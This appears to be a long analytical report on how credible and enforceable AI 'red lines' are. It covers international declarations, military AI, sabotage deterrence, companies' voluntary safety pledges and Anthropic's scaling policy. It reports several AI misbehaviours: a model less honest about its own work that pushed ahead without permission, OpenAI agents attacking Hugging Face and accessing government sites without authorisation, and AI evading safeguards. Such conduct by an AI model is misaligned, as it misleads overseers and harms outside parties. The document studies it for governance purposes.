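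"Involved" could cover very different degrees of human control. An officer who approves each strike is involved, but so, arguably, is one who approved the targeting software last year and has not looked at it since. Trump had ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in June, so even the rules behind the American half of the promise were changing.

### Who could enforce each line

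| Line | Who could detect a crossing | Who has authority to respond | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Developers, and any outsiders they let in | National governments, where their laws allow | Nothing under the statement itself |
| Global Call, 2025 | A proposed inspectorate | Proposed treaty members and national regulators | Refuse licences and punish violators, once the laws exist |
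| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No designated body | No designated body | Criticise |
| Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | The UN panel can report on risks but not inspect | None; it is a forum | Discuss the matter again in May 2027 |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Independent evaluators and a proposed institution | Each government at home | Convene states |
| US–China statements on nuclear weapons (2024) and military AI (2026) | Each side's spies, with difficulty | Each president over his own forces | Protest, or abandon the same restraint |

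Violations of the military red lines are the hardest to detect. A missile that waits for an officer's order looks the same from a satellite as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for that order overnight. Each government can still check its own forces, so the statements may be useful as internal rules even though neither side can verify the other's compliance.

Outsiders need the developer's permission to check compliance with red lines on how AI systems behave. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, a group that includes the Global Call's organisers, objected in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". Access alone would not be enough to verify compliance. According to the article on the OECD site, developers themselves probably cannot prove that a current language model will never cross a given line.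 Nobody fully understands how the models reach their outputs, and people keep finding new prompts that get around the safeguards. Ten thousand tests without a violation would be some evidence that a model respects a line, but a determined attacker might still find a prompt that makes it cross.

Penalties have another weakness here, because they work best on people who choose to break a rule. A developer that loses control of an AI system probably did not choose to, and if the result is as bad as the campaigners fear, there may be no regulator left to impose a penalty. The red line has to apply earlier, when someone decides whether to build or release the system, and this requires an authority that can refuse permission.

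The European Union can enforce red lines on a few uses of AI. Its AI Act bans social scoring and some kinds of manipulation and biometric surveillance, and regulators can fine a violator up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The law specifies the forbidden acts, the penalties and the authorities responsible for enforcement, though regulators may still miss violations. It applies only within the Union and to foreign companies that want to do business there.

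### The deadline at the end of 2026

As of 5 December 2026, 26 days before the Global Call's deadline, governments have not begun to negotiate the agreement it asked for. Its organisers were still urging them to open talks on 24 September. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted it within a year, which could be almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline. He leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to hold governments to that timetable.

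The appeal demands an operational agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026. That deadline was never realistic and will almost certainly pass without an agreement. Negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade, and under the timetable on the campaign's own website, governments would only start negotiations by the end of 2026, through a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers. There would have been no treaty by then even if every step had gone to plan.

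An unrealistic deadline can still put pressure on people. In the campaign's first six months, the organisers held six workshops in five countries, and participants kept naming the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The leaders who signed the September call also wanted verification and capability thresholds, which is close to what the campaign had asked for. But the only recent events they mentioned were AI systems evading safeguards and breaking into real computers, and warnings from scientists and executives. These events may have influenced the leaders more than the campaign did.

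### What a campaign can lose

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has no record of enforcement to damage, and if governments miss its deadline, the failure is theirs. It is like a residents' group that petitions the lakeside town to ban solvent by Christmas. If the council does nothing, nobody concludes that the residents were bluffing, because they never claimed they could ban it. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, published at the launch, already described an uphill battle to turn words into action.

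Repetition may weaken the phrase "red line". Nobel laureates issued a declaration in Rome in July 2026, and about two weeks later more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published another appeal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification in early September, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported. The leaders' call, the organisers' new statement, the Paris Call and the Barbados summit had all followed by the end of November. An official who reads seven such texts in under five months might reasonably start to read "red line" as a strong way of saying "concern". A government that later used the phrase to mean that it would act would then have to explain that it meant more than concern.

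Nobody has measured whether repeated appeals for red lines are making the phrase less credible, and the appeals differ. In September the organisers asked for a specific limit on AI systems that improve themselves, with a common threshold that someone other than the companies would verify. A narrower demand is easier to test and harder to satisfy with a declaration, so repeating it may make the phrase more credible.

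A government that draws a red line risks its credibility in a way that a campaigner petitioning for one does not. If journalists found that American or Chinese weapons were choosing and attacking targets with no human involved, the Shenzhen agreement would become evidence about whether the government responsible can be trusted to keep its word.

### Power and honesty

Press's current calculus theory holds that present power and interests determine credibility. On this theory, none of these declarations matters much, and the powers that count are the United States and China. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to the UN panel's report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise. The remaining 10 per cent is split between those who signed the leaders' call and the rest of the world.

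For now, national interests also work against enforceable red lines. In June, Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, but expressly rules out compulsory licensing. He told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. It could soon become another international body that violators can ignore.

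The theory explains why the nuclear line is the most believable of the set. Neither president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither needs inspections to make him keep the commitment. But the theory probably underestimates the influence of smaller countries. The Netherlands, whose prime minister signed the leaders' call, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could not inspect a laboratory in California, but every large AI developer depends on chips made with those machines. It is unclear whether the Dutch would use that leverage against American wishes.

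Sartori's account of honesty leads to a different conclusion about the same events. By openly refusing to accept global rules, Trump preserves America's credibility for any limit it does accept later. Signing a declaration and ignoring it would do more damage. The New Delhi text avoids this risk because it contains almost no commitments. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 of its members adopted, carries more risk because it calls for a ban on using AI for mass surveillance. Many of those governments still use AI to watch public places. They can say this isn't mass surveillance, and no inspector has the authority to overrule them.

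The two theories make different predictions about what would happen if Washington or Beijing changed its mind. Suppose an accident frightened both into wanting a strict limit in 2028. Press would expect others to believe them at once, because their interests had changed and they had the power to act. On the honesty account, people would first ask what had happened to the earlier declarations. The experiments in which people used both interests and past conduct suggest that a bad record would delay belief but not prevent it.

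### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a way to enforce a limit without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and signed the Global Call. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the AI company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage through AI if it could sabotage the rival's project. Spies would watch the project, hackers could quietly spoil its training, and missiles could destroy its data centres as a last resort. Since each side could do this to the other, neither should try to race ahead. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

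This proposal is a serious attempt to supply the missing means of enforcement. States would use espionage to detect violations, and cyberweapons and missiles would give them the capacity to act. They would still lack the legal authority, since a state that trains a powerful model has not attacked anybody, and bombing its data centre would be a use of force. States sometimes ignore that kind of objection, as the United States did in Syria in 2017.

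Sabotage also has an advantage over a fine, because the violator doesn't get to keep what it was after. Even so, it has to work very often. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 to the state that completes it. Its rivals have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, a 90 per cent chance of deciding to act if they do, and a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if they try. The chance that they stop it is

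0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73,

which leaves the project worth 0.27 × 100 − 20, or about 7. The state builds it. Sabotage would have to succeed more than four times in five to deter it, and a rival that only delays the project has not really stopped it.

Ninety per cent is a generous estimate of the chance of detecting a violation. A large data centre is easy to see from space, but a photograph doesn't show what the computers are doing, and a laboratory that finds a better training method can make rapid progress without adding a building. Spies would need continuing access to the laboratory or its networks to detect this.

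They would also need to recognize a bid for dominance, which is harder to identify than a single event like a missile launch. AI improves in steps, much as Schelling's child wades a little further from the shore each time, and every step has an innocent commercial explanation. The developers who issued the July 2026 appeal warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". A rival that took them seriously would have to decide whether they were close enough to justify an act of war.

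Vague threats sometimes deter. Eisenhower never said exactly what he would do about Quemoy, and a cautious state may stay well back from a line if it doesn't know exactly where the line is. But the states most tempted to race think caution will lose them the lead. They would also need some assurance that stopping would keep them safe, which mattered so much to Assad. A government that pauses its project because it fears sabotage has to believe that its rival's project will stop too.

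If a government announced such a threat and a rival then completed its project without interference, observers could not tell whether the government had backed down or had never noticed the project, just as they could not tell why the council imposed no fine. The government would have good reasons not to reveal which.

### Rules that came before their enforcement

Supporters of red lines reasonably answer that somebody has to draw a line before anyone will pay to enforce it. The UN panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI's risks is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The article on the OECD site compares AI to nuclear power, where regulators demand an extremely low chance of an accident whether or not the operator yet knows how to achieve it. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because nuclear regulators already have the power to refuse a licence, and the international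 red lines for AI have no such power behind them.

Chemical weapons are a better precedent. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague renounced shells designed to spread poison gas. Germany accepted the ban, but in 1915 it released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders rather than shells. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war more broadly, but provided no inspectors or penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, added both. Its inspectors have since overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons, everything that members had declared.

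So the rule did come first, by 72 years counting from the Geneva Protocol. In the meantime it held best where the victim could retaliate in kind. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use them against each other. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s, all against people who could not respond in kind. Fear of retaliation seems to explain much of the restraint credited to the norm.

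The norm against using gas still gave negotiators a text to build on, and it made governments that used gas lie about it, as Assad did after Ghouta. A government that denies breaking a rule accepts that the rule exists, which makes it easier for others to organise a response once they have the means.

The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which is a much weaker precedent. It had no inspectors either. The Soviet Union signed it and went on to build an enormous secret germ-weapons programme, and Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. AI work also takes place indoors, so states that stopped theirs because they trusted a rival's signature could likewise be unaware that the rival had continued.

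Another of the campaign's precedents, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, shows that medium-sized countries can agree on a binding rule without the largest military powers. Finland has since left the treaty and plans to buy a million anti-personnel mines for 100 million euros. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, connects this with the Finnish president's part in the leaders' call. The connection is weak evidence of dishonesty, because Finland withdrew openly, and by Downs and Jones's reasoning a change of heart about mines is little evidence of how a country will act on AI. But Finland left because it borders Russia, which never joined the ban, and came to think it could not safely accept a restraint that its neighbour did not. Countries that limit their own AI while the United States and China do not may face the same pressure.

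The fastest success was the effort to protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate but did not require anyone to cut production of ozone-destroying chemicals. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol made the framework enforceable by adding compulsory cuts and restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. AI is changing faster, however. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, so it would double three to six times in two years.

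As with AI today, only a few companies made most of the chemicals, which made regulation easier. But those companies could sell substitutes, and the United States, the largest producer, wanted the agreement.

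## Voluntary safety pledges by AI companies

AI companies have also drawn red lines, mostly for their own conduct and often at a government's request. Enough time has passed to check whether companies kept two sets of these voluntary pledges, one made to the White House in 2023 and the other to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### The White House commitments

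In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included having testers attack their models to find dangers, rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The White House set up no way to check whether the companies did any of this. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 16 companies using documents they had published by the end of 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it met the indicator.

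"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" scored 16 companies on whether their publicly disclosed behaviour met the commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and publishing details of how they protect their model weights could help someone steal them. A company that disclosed nothing about a commitment can therefore score zero on it even if it kept the commitment.

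How much silence reveals depends on how likely a company that kept its promise would be to say so. Suppose an observer is 70 per cent sure that a company protects its weights, and that companies which do so keep quiet about it six times in ten. Companies that don't protect them have nothing to report. If the observer finds no disclosure, the belief falls only to

0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.58.

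A company that offers a reward for reporting flaws has good reason to publicise it, because nobody can claim a reward they have never heard of. If such a company would keep quiet only one time in twenty, silence lowers the probability that a company offers a reward from 70 per cent to about 10 per cent. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and those zeros are much stronger evidence of broken promises than the zeros on model weights.

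High scores can mislead as well. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognize AI-generated sound and pictures, but eight of them made no models that produced either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps.

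The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already doing more of what the commitments asked. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Press would expect companies to keep the promises that suit them, and a record of keeping those is weak evidence of what they will do when a promise conflicts with their interests.

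### Who published a framework after Seoul

Each of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. This promise was easier to check, and its deadline was the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

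The commitments also contain a red line. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

About a week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not done everything they promised. In March, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks, one of them a draft. The number had not risen by November, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows which eight. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades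 nine large developers, updates the record to June 2026 for some of these companies.

| Signatories | Safety framework |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI | Published by March 2025 |
| xAI | Draft by March 2025, full version that August |
| IBM, Samsung | Only a related document |
| Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None by June 2026 |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None by November 2025 |

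By June 2026, Mistral was sixteen months late in publishing its safety framework. It is less clear whether Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) was late, because the Future of Life Institute (2025) had earlier recorded its framework as published. Z.ai had also told the institute in a survey that it had an internal plan for controlling artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. It preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached that level.

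Slower companies have a similar excuse under the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company behind its rivals can say it has no such model. But it still promised to publish a framework by a certain date, and could have explained its position there.

Checking whether a company follows its safety framework is much harder than checking whether it has published one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median score.

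### Disputes over particular promises

A year after the White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described several arguments about whether companies had kept them. One concerned bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, although the commitment covered them. Programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

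Stein-Perlman conceded that, because the wording was so vague, even a bounty with many exclusions "arguably complies". Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on bounties, using evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI may have changed its programme in the meantime, or the scorers may have been more lenient. Either way, it is hard to punish a company for breaking a promise when careful readers disagree about what it promised.

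Another dispute concerned tests of whether a model can copy itself, which the commitments specifically mention. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run these tests. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a step towards self-replication. That is a sensible substitute, since a model that cannot break into computers will have difficulty spreading to them, but it is not the test Meta had promised.

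The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a single week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The commitment required testing but did not specify how long it should take.

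A more recent dispute concerns Anthropic's limits on military use, which rule out fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute, journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. He may have read the limit correctly, but if he did not know how the system was used, he had to take the military's word that a human made the decision. Anthropic can refuse to sell its models, but it may be unable to detect when a customer violates its limits.

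### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic also kept its limits on military use even though it lost a Pentagon contract as a result. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company refused.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff reported in The Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026) that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but less honest about what it had done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

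OpenAI had already slowed down that summer. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it had early evidence that another Astra model might have hacking abilities that its own framework classed as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. New monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20 per cent.

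The lost weeks and computing power are sunk costs in Fearon's sense, since OpenAI cannot recover them. They are better evidence that it takes safety seriously than another promise would be. However, most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which also set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. If the company had released the model and said it had passed, few outsiders could have contradicted it.

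OpenAI had other reasons for caution. A model that misleads users about its work is a poor product. The announcement came a day before AI executives went to the White House, where companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments. TechSpot noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies to slow down or face action in the Senate, little more than a week before OpenAI's August slowdown. An outsider who sees only that a company kept its pledge cannot tell whether it did so out of honesty, commercial interest, or political pressure.

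### Who punishes a broken pledge

Employees are often the first to know when a company breaks a pledge. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

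These resignations embarrassed both companies, but the reported complaints were about the companies' general conduct rather than a particular broken promise, so it is unclear how much of the embarrassment was an audience cost. Resignations can also make the next broken promise more likely, because the employees who care most about safety are no longer there to object.

Customers can punish a company for breaking a safety pledge by buying from someone else, but they may not want the pledge kept. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer by keeping a limit. An ordinary business that wants a faster or more obedient model may also prefer that a company drop its pledge. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many customers an AI company loses when it breaks a safety pledge.

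Rivals may respond to a broken pledge by weakening their own pledges. In April 2025 OpenAI added an escape clause to its framework, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

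A clause that lets a company drop its safeguards if a competitor does works somewhat like the threat of retaliation that discouraged Germany and Britain from using gas in the Second World War. A company gains less by dropping its safeguards if its competitors will immediately do the same. But the public bears much of the added risk when the second company follows the first, and a company that is falling behind may welcome the excuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors.

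The institute's panel of seven experts complained about this "moving goalpost", but its grades show no consistent penalty for retreating. Between the winter 2025 index and the summer 2026 one, Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C and Meta rose from D to D+. The grades cover 37 indicators, so other changes may have hidden a penalty. They also measure safety practices rather than how much the experts trust the companies' remaining promises.

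Legislators can impose the heaviest penalties, and California and New York now require developers to report certain serious incidents. But a new law usually applies to every large developer, so a company that provokes one by breaking its pledge shares the burden with companies that kept theirs.

### What happened in other industries

The chemical industry had the same problem of shared blame. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls in the following years showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that its roughly 180 members had to adopt.

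Responsible Care required companies to have a programme for reducing waste but did not specify how much to eliminate. Each company graded its own progress and sent the result to the association, with no outside check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules but had never done so.

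In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared chemical companies that had joined Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme, with those that had not. They found no evidence that members were cleaning up faster than other companies, and some evidence that they were doing so more slowly. The results favoured sceptics, who expected some companies to join for the good name and do little, over supporters, who expected peer pressure and shared expertise to improve members' behaviour even without penalties. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties.

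Shared blame can make ignoring a voluntary code profitable. Suppose a company saves 5 by ignoring the code, and the resulting scandal costs the industry 30, split evenly among 15 companies. The offender loses 2 and still comes out 3 ahead, while the other 14 lose 28 between them. Lenox (2004) makes the same point about who bears the cost when self-regulation fails in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. AI companies may be less exposed to this problem than chemical companies were, because there are fewer leading developers and people know some of them by name.

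Exposure eventually helped. A Responsible Care representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the industry had replaced its old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. The pressure came from researchers who could measure pollution at individual plants, and nobody can yet measure AI companies' safety practices so directly.

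Emissions targets provide better evidence about what happens to a company after it misses a goal. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

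Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair, one of the companies that stopped mentioning their targets, did not mention its old target when 2020 arrived and had set new ones for 2025 and 2045. Some of these companies had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. But among all the companies in this group whose results Jiang and colleagues could calculate, 63 per cent would have missed the original target.

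Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in a company's share price, the tone of its news coverage, its environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders after it missed its target. Companies had received better coverage and higher ratings when they announced the targets. With only 88 missed targets to study, the researchers could have overlooked a small penalty, but they would probably have detected a severe one.

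Few people knew about the failures. Journalists covered only three of the 88, and all three companies had admitted missing their targets in their own reports. Suppose that announcing a target brings praise worth 1, that the company has an even chance of missing it, and that a miss which makes the news costs 20. The expected penalty is

0.5 × (3/88) × 20 = 0.34,

so the company gains by making the promise. If every miss made the news, the expected penalty would be 10, and a company that doubtful of success would do better to say nothing.

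FedEx and Kraft Heinz, two of the companies whose failures made the news, lost about 4 and 6 per cent of their market value in the days around the coverage, relative to what investors would otherwise have expected. Both then faced environmental proposals from shareholders. This suggests that investors may care about a broken promise when they hear of it, though two cases are weak evidence and other news may have affected the shares. Jiang and colleagues worry that honest companies end up worse off than those that hide their failures.

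The evidence from climate targets may not fully apply to AI. A missed emissions target rarely frightens anyone, whereas an AI system that attacks another company's computers attracts attention even if nobody remembers the pledge. Far more journalists also cover OpenAI than cover the average company with a climate target. A serious accident could therefore bring a heavy penalty, but a skipped test or a quietly weakened threshold is more like a missed emissions target and could go largely unnoticed.

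### Where the comparison with states breaks down

Research on states mostly concerns threats, whereas AI companies mostly promise restraint. A government that fails to punish a violation may have lacked the aircraft, allies or evidence to do so. A company that promised not to release a dangerous model can almost always keep that promise, because it only has to hold the model back. Observers therefore learn more about a company's honesty and priorities when it breaks such a promise than they learn about a government's when it fails to carry out a threat.

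Some pledges depend on abilities that a company may lack. The attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI had failed to control its own agents, not because the company decided to attack. A company that promises to keep its model weights safe may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. These companies are more like the town that promised to fine polluters but had no laboratory, and people may blame them as much for making the promise as for failing to keep it.

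In the research on audience costs, the closest match to most company pledges is a president's promise to stay out of a conflict, which he broke in an experiment by Levy and colleagues. Participants knew exactly what he had promised and what he had done, but people judging an AI company often know neither.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and later changed those policies. Obama could not revise his remark about chemical weapons in the same way after the attack on Ghouta, because Assad, Congress and the French had all heard it.

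This gives a company a third choice besides keeping a promise and breaking it. Suppose that keeping a promise would cost 10, that getting caught breaking it would cost 12, and that rewriting it would bring criticism worth 3. A company that could only keep or break the promise would keep it. If it can also rewrite it, it will do that. More generally, a company that cares only about these costs keeps a pledge when

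cost of keeping < the smaller of the costs of breaking and rewriting.

Harsher punishment for breaking the promise makes no difference here, because the company was never going to break it.

Revising a pledge can be honest. The Seoul signatories said their approaches might change as the science developed, and promised to explain the changes publicly. A company that learns its tests are useless should replace them. In Sartori's account, openly withdrawing a commitment before acting against it damages a speaker's reputation for honesty less than being caught in a breach. But people who relied on the original limit still lose its protection, and they have reason to expect further revisions.

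Outsiders also often cannot see a company cross its own line. Videos of the victims at Ghouta appeared within hours, but a company can cut short a safety test or ignore a warning without anyone outside noticing. A broken pledge may therefore go unpunished because people don't know about it, rather than because they don't care. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's failures in 2026 came from the company's own disclosures, including cases in which its agents accessed government websites without authorization. If customers and legislators punish those disclosures more harshly than silence, other companies have a reason to disclose less.

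## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause work on its AI models if their dangers exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The company, its employees and its critics have argued about the decision in unusual detail, which makes it the best-documented case of an AI developer withdrawing one of its own red lines.

### The 2023 policy

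Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help somebody produce biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards for any model that reached one. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 added protection against the theft of model weights and against people with modest skills who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what those models would require.

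Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were not ready in time, where scaling means training more powerful models. It could always pause, even if it was unable to build a safeguard. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy and that eleven others have since adopted similar ones.

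The policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. This change extended the clause from an emergency that might never occur to conditions that could arise in an ordinary year of competition.

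Other revisions also made the policy easier to keep. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. In a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said that if it needed ASL-3 safeguards but did not have them ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which left room for stopgaps short of a pause.

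### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards are not ready | Promised, with an escape clause | Dropped |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | In force from May 2025 | Kept, whatever competitors do |
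| Security against theft by foreign states | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended to the industry |
| Written case that the risks of automated AI research are under control | Required once a model could replace a junior researcher | Recommended to the industry, at a higher threshold |
| Risk Reports on all public models and some internal ones | None | Every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals that do not bind the company |
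| Outside review of Risk Reports | None | Required only for extremely capable models with heavily redacted reports |

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, but Williams and Freund point out that it changed its starting point for future ones. It used to start from strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker requirements and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promised to try to match any competitor whose safeguards work better at a similar cost.

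### Anthropic's reasons

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the old policy had partly worked. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed its staff to build better filters for dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months.

But Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

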